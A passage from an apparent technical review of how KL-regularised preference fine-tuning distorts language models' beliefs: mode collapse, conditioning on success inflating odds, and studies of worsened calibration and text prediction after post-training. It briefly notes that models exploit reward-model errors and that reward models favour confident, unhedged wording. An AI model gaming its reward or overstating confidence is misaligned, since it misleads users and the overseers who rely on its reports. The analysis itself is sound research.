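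A model with the same limitation could have come almost twice as close to the ideal distribution in total variation distance, so the objective caused much of the collapse. Even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed under gradient training when the penalty was weak enough. This is a toy example, and Dymetman presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

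Random sampling can also cause collapse. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update with binary rewards preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. Real updates, however, use a limited number of samples, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 might produce two "yes" answers out of ten and move toward 0.2. It then draws its next samples from the shifted distribution. Once an answer is rare, training hardly ever samples it, so it has little chance to restore the answer's probability.

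Huang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the updates, this noise lowers the expected entropy even when every answer earns the same reward and the average update is zero. Any single update can still raise or lower the entropy. So a reward that is the same for every answer leaves a belief unchanged at the exact optimum, but long training on small samples can still gradually make that belief more concentrated.

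### Limits of the Bayesian reading

This collapse is compatible with a weaker Bayesian reading, in which fine-tuning poorly approximates a well-defined posterior. A harder problem is that a reward usually isn't a likelihood. Subtracting a constant makes the numbers valid probabilities, but nobody has measured whether graders approve 13.5% of "no" answers. That figure depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same graders and rewards would give a supposed approval rate of 0.005%.

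The procedure also lets developers count the same evidence twice. A Bayesian shouldn't become more confident on hearing the same report again, but if developers take the tuned model as the new reference and train it again with the same reward, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.76 to 0.96.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They also note that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that the language model can exploit the reward model's errors.

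Commenters on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, disagreed about whether the penalty is principled. One argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs, that staying close to web text is more of a hack, and that developers who want varied outputs should reward variety directly. Another replied that staying close to existing data is principled if the goal is to predict the world well. The first view seems right for a model that writes code, which may need only one good answer, and the second for a forecaster, whose probabilities matter even when only one outcome occurs.

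The formula also assumes a particular KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing its direction, to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, leads to a different optimum:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the flight example, this gives "yes" a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.76. The distinction matters in practice because GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, may have estimated the reversed divergence by accident. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, find that methods differ in the direction of the divergence and in how they estimate it.

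Some developers leave out the penalty. The optimum then doesn't depend on the base model, and if several outputs share the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good. The blog post gives the example of a model that was rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". It learned to mention Paris as often as possible, although additional mentions earned no more reward.

Reasoning training doesn't always include a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues call KL regularization "ubiquitous", and Dymetman describes a penalized objective as dominant but cites 2025 work that drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. Huang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give the standard objective as expected reward alone. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise sets $\beta$ to zero in its basic form of training on task rewards. We therefore can't assume that the Bayesian reading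 applies to a reasoning model unless its developers say how they trained it.

A model trained without an explicit penalty may still stay close to the starting model for a while. One commenter on the blog post noted that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how fast the model changes, so the penalty can be removed with suitable tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the starting model.

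*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why stopping early can work. Under idealized learning without a penalty, the log odds between two outcomes change in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If learning proceeds at a steady rate, the model at any moment is a tilted version of the starting model, with an effective $\beta$ that keeps shrinking. In the flight example, the model would pass through 0.54 and 0.76 on its way to near certainty, and how much of the original forecast remained would depend on when the developers stopped training.

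## Why conditioning on success distorts beliefs about chance

Suppose a language model advises people choosing between a gamble and a safe option. Its answer says which option to take and what will happen. The gamble pays 1 with 10% probability and otherwise nothing, while the safe option always pays 0.5. The reference model recommends each option half the time, and when it recommends the gamble, it correctly predicts a win 10% of the time. If developers tilt the whole answer toward reward, the tuned model predicts a win in 86% of the answers that recommend the gamble. The tilting formula raises the probability of any high-reward answer, whether the reward comes from a good choice or from good luck.

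### Tilting everything or only the choice

With $\beta = 0.25$, the three possible answers get these probabilities:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0.05 | 1 | $0.05 \times e^4 = 2.73$ | 0.397 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.45 | 0 | $0.45 \times e^0 = 0.45$ | 0.065 |
| Safe option | 0.50 | 0.5 | $0.5 \times e^2 = 3.69$ | 0.537 |

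The gamble's total is 0.46, and 0.397/0.463 gives the 86% chance of winning.

The alternative is to tilt only the choice and keep the chance of winning at 10%. The gamble is then worth its average reward of 0.1, so its weight is proportional to $e^{0.4} = 1.49$, compared with $e^2 = 7.39$ for the safe option. The probability of choosing the gamble falls to 0.17.

A weaker KL penalty makes the difference larger. The average rewards below use the true odds. The reference model averages 0.30.

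| β | Tilt everything: gamble | Tilt everything: win, given gamble | Tilt everything: average reward | Tilt choice only: gamble | Tilt choice only: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9996 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, tilting everything does worse than no tuning, because the model nearly always recommends a gamble that it wrongly predicts will win.

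*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) contrasts the same two calculations in a one-step problem with two uncertain rewards. Exact control as inference exponentiates each possible reward and then averages the results. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for random choices averages the rewards first and then exponentiates the average. The order makes no difference when each action has only one possible reward.

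### Paying for luck

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account of the problem. Control as inference conditions on success, which in a deterministic environment changes only the probabilities of the agent's actions. If chance plays a part, success is also evidence that chance outcomes went well, so conditioning on it changes their probabilities too.

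The value of an action is then a soft maximum over its outcomes instead of an average. For the gamble, this is

$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = 0.25 \ln\big(0.1\,e^4 + 0.9\big) = 0.46,$$

although the gamble pays only 0.1 on average. Levine explains the gap by saying that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the environment, at a price that depends on how far it departs from the true odds. In the example, moving the odds of winning from 10% to 86% raises the gamble's average reward to 0.86. The KL divergence between the two sets of odds is 1.58 nats, which costs 0.40 after multiplying by $\beta$ and leaves 0.46.

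Levine warns that this can lead to disastrous choices, because one very good outcome can outweigh likely and terrible ones. If losing the gamble gave a reward of −10 instead of 0, its average reward would be −8.9. Its soft maximum would still be 0.42, and the tilted model would select it 42% of the time.

Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the agent's policy change. The value of an action then depends on the average value of what follows, as it does when only the choice is tilted. The result is a constrained approximation to the exact posterior. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* shows that a different approximation, which fits the environment's probabilities separately from the policy, tilts them toward high-value states again. The modeler therefore has to add the constraint to get the correct odds, since Bayes' rule alone does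 not supply it.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, 2024) compares several kinds of inference used for planning. It concludes that the earlier kinds work well only when randomness is low, and that planning needs its own weighting of the entropy terms.

### Learning from lucky successes

The same error appears without exponentials when a model learns from records of past behavior. A return-conditioned model, such as the Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward that eventually followed. To use it, someone specifies a high total reward and takes the actions the model predicts.

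Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task with three actions that were equally common in the training data. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that ended with a reward of 1 used this bad gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 will therefore choose the bad gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has. In their experiment, a return-conditioned model averaged −0.02, while a method that estimates the value of each action reached the maximum of 1.

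They also prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how chance turned out. Goals based on total reward usually don't meet this condition. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that carry no information about luck and labels each episode with its group's average reward. In the gamble example, every gamble, including the winning ones, would be labeled 0.1, so a request for 0.5 would always produce the safe option. On two harder tasks, Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.99 and 0.81 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions only on what the agent controls, and also reports better results in highly random environments.

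Conditioning on success doesn't always lead to bad choices. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning can't make a policy worse if the success label is faithful, meaning that the chance of being labeled a success equals the reward. In the gamble example, half of the safe choices and a tenth of the gambles would then count as successes. Imitating these successes gives a 17% chance of gambling and raises the average reward from 0.30 to 0.43. But every successful gamble was a win, so a model that also learned the odds from these cases would wrongly expect every gamble to win, even though its choices had improved.

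The guarantee also depends on how outcomes are labeled. If developers count only rewards above 0.5 as successes, every success is a winning gamble, and the model learns to gamble every time. Russo shows the same effect with 100 options, one of which is reliably good. Raising the threshold helps at first because it picks out the good option, but a very high threshold favors volatile options with poor averages. Exponentiated reward also skews the labels, since with $\beta = 0.25$ every win counts as a success but only 13.5% of safe choices do.

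Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this bias because it counts losses as well as wins. Its updates are still noisy, since a single lucky win will reinforce the gamble until enough losses offset it. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by estimating the reward a different action would have received under the same luck, and give conditions under which the average update stays correct.

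### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can also become too optimistic without any tilting or request for success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns to predict what the expert does and finds. Once the expert has picked a box, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is in it, which is correct as a forecast of the expert.

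Now the model has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats its pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, though the correct probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which can affect what happens later but aren't evidence about what was already true. This requires knowing which variables cause which. The self-delusion problem matters less when the model can observe what the expert knew.

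Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goals. Asking for a prize is an action by the user and carries no information about which box has it. A model that conditions on the request as though it were an observed result will draw false conclusions about the boxes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies this to agents created by prompting a predictive model, and adds a second problem, predictor-policy incoherence, which can make a model too pessimistic. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates it with a mountain race. A ridge path leads to the finish if the runner turns the right way at a fork, and into a chasm otherwise. A slower forest path succeeds three times in four whichever way the runner turns. A model of runners who turn at random gives the ridge a success rate of one half, so conditioning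 on success makes it choose the ridge only 40% of the time. Yet the same conditioning would make it turn the right way at the fork every time, so it would always succeed on the ridge.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces incoherence, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from favoring gambles that succeed by luck. In the gamble example with $\beta = 0.1$, one round of conditioning raises the probability of gambling to 0.94. A second round, with the same success criterion and new outcomes drawn at the true odds, raises it above 0.99.

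### What a language model writes and what it reads

Russo treats text generation as deterministic because choosing a token just adds it to the text. Conditioning on success therefore can't distort the process that produces the text. But when the model writes "the gamble will win", the formula treats that claim as one more choice, even though the model doesn't control whether the gamble wins.

Whether this inflates the odds depends on what the graders reward. If they score the advice as though the promised win were real, training favors both recommending the gamble and claiming it will win, and the stated chance of winning rises to 86%. If they place the bet and reward the actual result, "gamble, you will win" and "gamble, you will lose" both get an average reward of 0.1. The stated chance of winning then stays at 10%, and the probability of recommending the gamble falls to 17%. So a model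 can give a recommendation and state facts in the same answer without overstating the odds, provided the reward doesn't depend on how pleasant the facts sound.

An agent with tools is less exposed to this distortion because something other than the model supplies the outcome. Developers usually exclude prompts, user turns and tool outputs from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends training on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not on tool results or retrieved passages. If developers also rewarded the tool results, every winning episode would directly raise the probability the model assigns to a win.

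They have usually had other reasons for the exclusion. *VerlTool* (2025) says that tool outputs can destabilize training because the current model didn't generate them. *Search-R1* (2025) found that excluding retrieved text made training more stable and improved results for models that use a search engine.

Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions of tool outputs even when the loss excludes them, because the same weights produce both the actions and the predictions. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. Training on only the agent's actions made the models worse than the base models at predicting that output, and training on both prevented the decline. Worse predictions aren't necessarily optimistic, however. Training on the output also teaches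 correct odds only if the recorded sessions include failures, since a model trained only on successful sessions would learn to expect gambles to succeed.

The model's own reasoning remains a weak point. An agent may imagine what a tool will return before calling it, and developers do train on this imagined result. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may take actions whose preconditions don't hold, and suggests checking with the environment first. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own search results before answering. Excluding those results from the loss improved performance. It also stops reward from directly changing the supposed facts, although training on the answer can still change them through the shared weights.

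### Scoring plans with an unbiased forecast

The newer version of active inference avoids the error by forecasting first and then comparing the forecast with the preference prior. If the preference prior is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.25$ as before, its probabilities are 87% for a reward of 1, 12% for a reward of 0.5, and 2% for no reward. The agent still forecasts that the gamble will win 10% of the time. If there is no ambiguity, the gamble's expected free energy is 3.42 nats and the safe option's is 2.14. An agent that turns these scores into choice probabilities gambles 22% of the time, slightly more than the 17% from tilting only the choice, because the uncertainty that the gamble's outcome resolves lowers its expected free energy.

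Multiplying the forecast by the preference prior, instead of comparing the two, would again give the 86% chance of winning. One formulation of active inference has a similar effect. *Generalised free energy and active inference*, by Parr and Friston, includes preferred outcomes in the model the agent uses for prediction, so that a single quantity can determine both beliefs and plans. They report that this doesn't affect beliefs about the past but distorts beliefs about the future "in an optimistic fashion".

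Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) also aim for a single objective in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They add a preference prior and several information-seeking priors to the agent's predictive model, and the result is expected free energy plus a complexity term that penalizes changing beliefs. This penalty discourages the agent from overestimating its odds, much like the penalty for assuming good luck in Levine's account. But because the penalty is finite, the forecast can still be distorted if the agent can adjust the forecast and the plan together. To be sure the gamble's forecast odds stay at 10%, the modeler has to fix the forecast before adding the preferences.

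## Calibration before and after preference fine-tuning

The tilting formula predicts that preference fine-tuning will make a calibrated model worse at forecasting unless the reward meets fairly strict conditions. Most evidence on whether this happens comes from quiz and exam questions, because researchers already know the answers.

### Three measures of confidence

MMLU, a widely used test, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. A researcher shows a model a question and its lettered options, then reads the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. If the model is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

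Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this comparison to one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, and is 60% confident on another 40 and gets 55% right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

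Some studies calculate expected calibration error (ECE) using only the model's top answer to each question, while others use all four options, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

Token probabilities are less useful for open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and many companies don't release them. Researchers can instead ask the model how confident it is, which gives its stated confidence. They can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 45 of 50 answers are Paris, the model's confidence by this measure is 90%, even if its stated confidence is only 70%.

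### The first before-and-after measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Versions fine-tuned with human feedback looked very miscalibrated.

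Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5 in each, which means dividing every log probability by 2.5 and renormalizing. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes 76%.

Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly but never changes which answer is most likely. In the flight example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.76. A temperature of 2.5 lowers it only to 0.61, and no temperature can bring it below 0.5. Temperature can therefore undo sharpening, in which a model becomes surer of whatever it already favored, but not a reversal toward the pleasant answer. Since the adjustment worked on the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, fine-tuning seems to have mostly sharpened them. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that temperature can't repair.

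The best-known measurement comes from a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so the model's calibration had apparently worsened without a loss of accuracy.

This shows that post-training can harm calibration a great deal, but the result covers only one model on part of one test. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method, so outsiders can't tell which step was responsible. Results also vary with the model and the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of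 confidence. However, this compares two generations of model rather than one model before and after fine-tuning.

### Six matched pairs

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. To test whether the chat format causes any loss of calibration, they ran each post-trained model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

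| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made calibration worse in all six models, and the chat template added a little more error. With the plain prompt, average accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, also got worse in every model. Because it is a proper scoring rule, this means the post-trained models gave worse forecasts overall, even though they picked the right answer more often.

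The size of the change varies widely between models. With the chat template, ECE rose by 0.05 in the larger Llama model and by 0.36 in the smaller Gemma model. Developers' training methods probably explain some of this variation, but the models also differ in size and training data.

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. However, the fine-tuning it tested wasn't preference fine-tuning.

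### Which stage does the damage

The six pairs can't show how much of the harm comes from preferences, because post-training includes several kinds of training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the stages separately. During pretraining, calibration generally improved as models got larger and trained for longer. Training the base model LLaMA-7B to imitate example answers then generally made calibration worse, and more so the longer it went on. Synthetic examples from an OpenAI model did more harm than conversations written by volunteers, possibly because they were less varied.

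Zhu and colleagues then applied three rounds of reinforcement learning with a reward model to the version trained on synthetic examples. This did not make its calibration significantly worse than it already was. This evidence suggests that the loss of calibration comes from learning to imitate an assistant, and that training on preferences adds little to it.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it trained on example answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization. The last was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

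Several differences could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for reinforcement learning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They had found that LoRA reduced the harm to calibration from imitation training, so it may have limited the harm from preference training too. Their preference rankings came from GPT-4, not from people. They also measured token probabilities, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement across samples.

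The Mistral comparison is better evidence about preference fine-tuning because it isolates that step without starting from a badly calibrated model. But it covers a single lineage, and Laubrock's study of authorship judgments also found changes during imitation training. Attributing all of the miscalibration in post-trained models to preferences would therefore be a mistake.

### Calibration of meaning

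The Mistral comparison was part of a much larger study by Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, including the smallest ones, were nearly always well calibrated, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

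Base models' good calibration here is surprising, since pretraining scores individual tokens and not whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining minimizes log loss, so it should already have made any simple change that lowers it. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, reducing the probability of every wording of that answer could lower its log loss from about 0.70 to 0.67 nats.

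They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its log loss. The adjustments multiply the probability of the model's top answer by an exponential factor and renormalize, as reward tilting does with high-reward outputs. In preference fine-tuning, the tilt is chosen to raise reward, regardless of its effect on log loss. It can still improve forecasts if the reward carries information about which answers are right. The theory therefore explains why preference fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to preserve calibration, but it doesn't predict that calibration must get worse.

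The explanation also requires the model to predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when it has to work through a hard mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on such problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a large minority of samples disagreed with it. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set. So even without preference fine-tuning, a model that reasons before answering may not keep the calibration it has when it answers directly.

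*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on rephrased questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. Combining answers across several phrasings hardly improved the base model's calibration, because it was already well calibrated on each phrasing alone.

### Stated confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) looked for a way around these problems in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five post-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its probabilities. On science questions the two were close, at 0.201 and 0.219, but the error for stated confidence fell to 0.056 when the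 model had to give four guesses and a probability for each. Claude 1's stated confidence, however, was slightly worse calibrated than its probabilities on two of the three tests when it gave a single guess.

Token probabilities weren't available for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times. Their comparison therefore shows that stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement across samples. They didn't report stated confidence for base models, so the study can't show whether post-training had harmed its calibration.

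Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made that comparison, and their results are less encouraging. They measured confidence as a stated percentage, as a phrase such as "somewhat high", and as the probability of the token "true" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. In all six pairs, the post-trained model did worse than its base version by all three methods. For percentages, average ECE rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat template. The same post-trained models' token probabilities had a much lower average ECE of 0.22.

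Part of the disagreement with Tian and colleagues comes from what the models had to judge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that said "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test. If it judged only its own top answers, and 70% of those were right, saying "90%" every time would give an ECE of 0.20. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, even though only one option was correct.

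Those totals are for answers presented as the assistant's own. When the same answers appeared in the user's message, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%, and calibration improved. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer rather than on what the model can tell about it.

### Why confidence rises

Rewarding correct answers is enough to cause sharpening, as in the flight example, even if graders don't favor confidence. A calibrated model that is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another is right 52% of the time if it samples from these probabilities ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and 60% of the time if it always gives the likelier answer. Training toward certainty therefore improves the model's answers, but makes its token probabilities and its agreement across samples useless for predicting whether an answer is right.

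Developers may accept worse calibration in exchange for fewer false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions, and that post-training reduces them but makes the model less calibrated.

Reward models can also give higher ratings to confident language itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to identical answers and had reward models rate them. The models consistently gave higher ratings to the versions with high confidence scores, even for answers that graders had originally rejected. Since only the confidence score differed, answer quality can't explain the higher ratings.

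*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The model therefore penalized both emphasis and hedging relative to plain statements, and hedging more heavily. Favoring plain statements may still encourage overconfidence, because people relied on them 86% of the time, compared with 89% for emphatic statements and 10% for hedged ones.

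If the plain and hedged versions of an answer differed by this much, tilting with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of the plain version by about 360. A model could learn to drop its hedges this way without changing its probabilities for the answers themselves. The same study found that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at higher temperatures, which suggests that confident wording and sharpened probabilities are separate problems.

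*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on training and tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because they think adding separate tests for hallucination won't remove the incentive to guess. Such scoring can change whether a model answers without changing how likely it thinks each answer is. Later experiments change the reward to restore calibration.

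### How often deployed models guess

Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders usually can't measure calibration before and after post-training, but they can measure how often the released models guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in six subject areas and penalizes wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

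In one set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 67% of the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%, and the next lowest rates were 12% and 13%. A model therefore doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. Developers can influence the rate by changing how they reward wrong answers and refusals.

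These rates don't measure calibration, though. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answers on 100 questions and 30% on another 100, and is calibrated on both sets. A copy that always answers gets 75 questions wrong and declines none, so its rate is 100%. A copy that answers only when the probability is above 50% gets five wrong and declines 100, so its rate is about 5%. Both copies have the same beliefs and differ only in when they answer.

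The rates also don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because deployed models differ in their base models, training data and the rewards used at every stage. One model might guess more than another because graders preferred confident answers, because its training on checkable tasks never rewarded "I don't know", or because the other model's developers trained it to decline.

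## Prediction of human text and behavior after post-training

Exam questions have right answers, so a post-trained model can become overconfident and still answer more of them correctly. Most of the text people write and many of the choices they make have no right answer, so to predict them well, a model's probabilities have to match how often people write or choose each option. Base models learn to do this for text, and post-training usually makes them worse at it. Post-training often makes them worse at predicting behavior too, but there are large exceptions.

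### Next-token prediction

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) were among the first to describe this loss as a trade-off. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with preference-tuned versions (Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and a tuned OLMo). Their nine test corpora included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news stories newer than the models, instructions, and conversations with assistants. The tuned models were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in the conversations, which most resemble the text that developers tune assistants to produce.

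Researchers often report this kind of loss as perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 64 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 64 equally likely words. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) measured perplexity for Llama 2 on newspaper text and short stories, one sentence at a time. For the smallest model, perplexity on the newspaper text doubled from 76 in the base version to 153 in the chat version, an increase of one bit of surprisal per word. Across three model sizes and both kinds of text, surprisal was between 0.4 and 1.0 bits per word higher in the chat versions.

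Fine-tuning changed how Llama 2 ranked possible next words, as well as its confidence in them. Li and colleagues had the model guess the last word of a story passage until it reached the right one. The base model with 7 billion parameters made 7.6 wrong guesses on average, and the chat version made 10.0. With 70 billion parameters, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6. Overconfidence alone could not explain these differences, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

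Li and colleagues also trained both versions of each model further on text from the test corpora. The tuned versions still did worse, so a little more training on ordinary text doesn't make up the difference. This doesn't settle whether the network still contains the original predictions.

Newer models also predict text worse after post-training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of writing, and gave each post-trained model whichever of three prompt formats suited it best. On free text, the post-trained model predicted worse in 117 of 144 comparisons, better in two, and tied in 25. Even on chatbots' replies, prediction loss roughly doubled for Gemma and rose by 36% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

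### Anchor spans

Tuned models are very good at predicting their own text. When Li and colleagues had them continue their own output, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On human-written text, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models.

Li and colleagues investigated what made this output so predictable by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligning them using software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The tuned models' answers shared "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. For example, nearly all of one model's answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript contained the same phrases in the same order. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of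 a tuned model's answers to a prompt. The base models' answers had no such structure, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a similar narrowing in a newer model, Qwen3 14B. It sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and post-trained versions, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups per question on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.6. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the post-trained model's answers were in one group. Because the grouping relied on wording, some of the base model's groups probably contained the same answer in different words.

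Li and colleagues think anchor spans help a model plan. Organizing a long answer requires some idea of what the next paragraph will contain, and a writer who knows they will reach a certain phrase can write toward it. This resembles the optimistic version of active inference, since a tuned model makes its predictions of its own text come true by writing the text.

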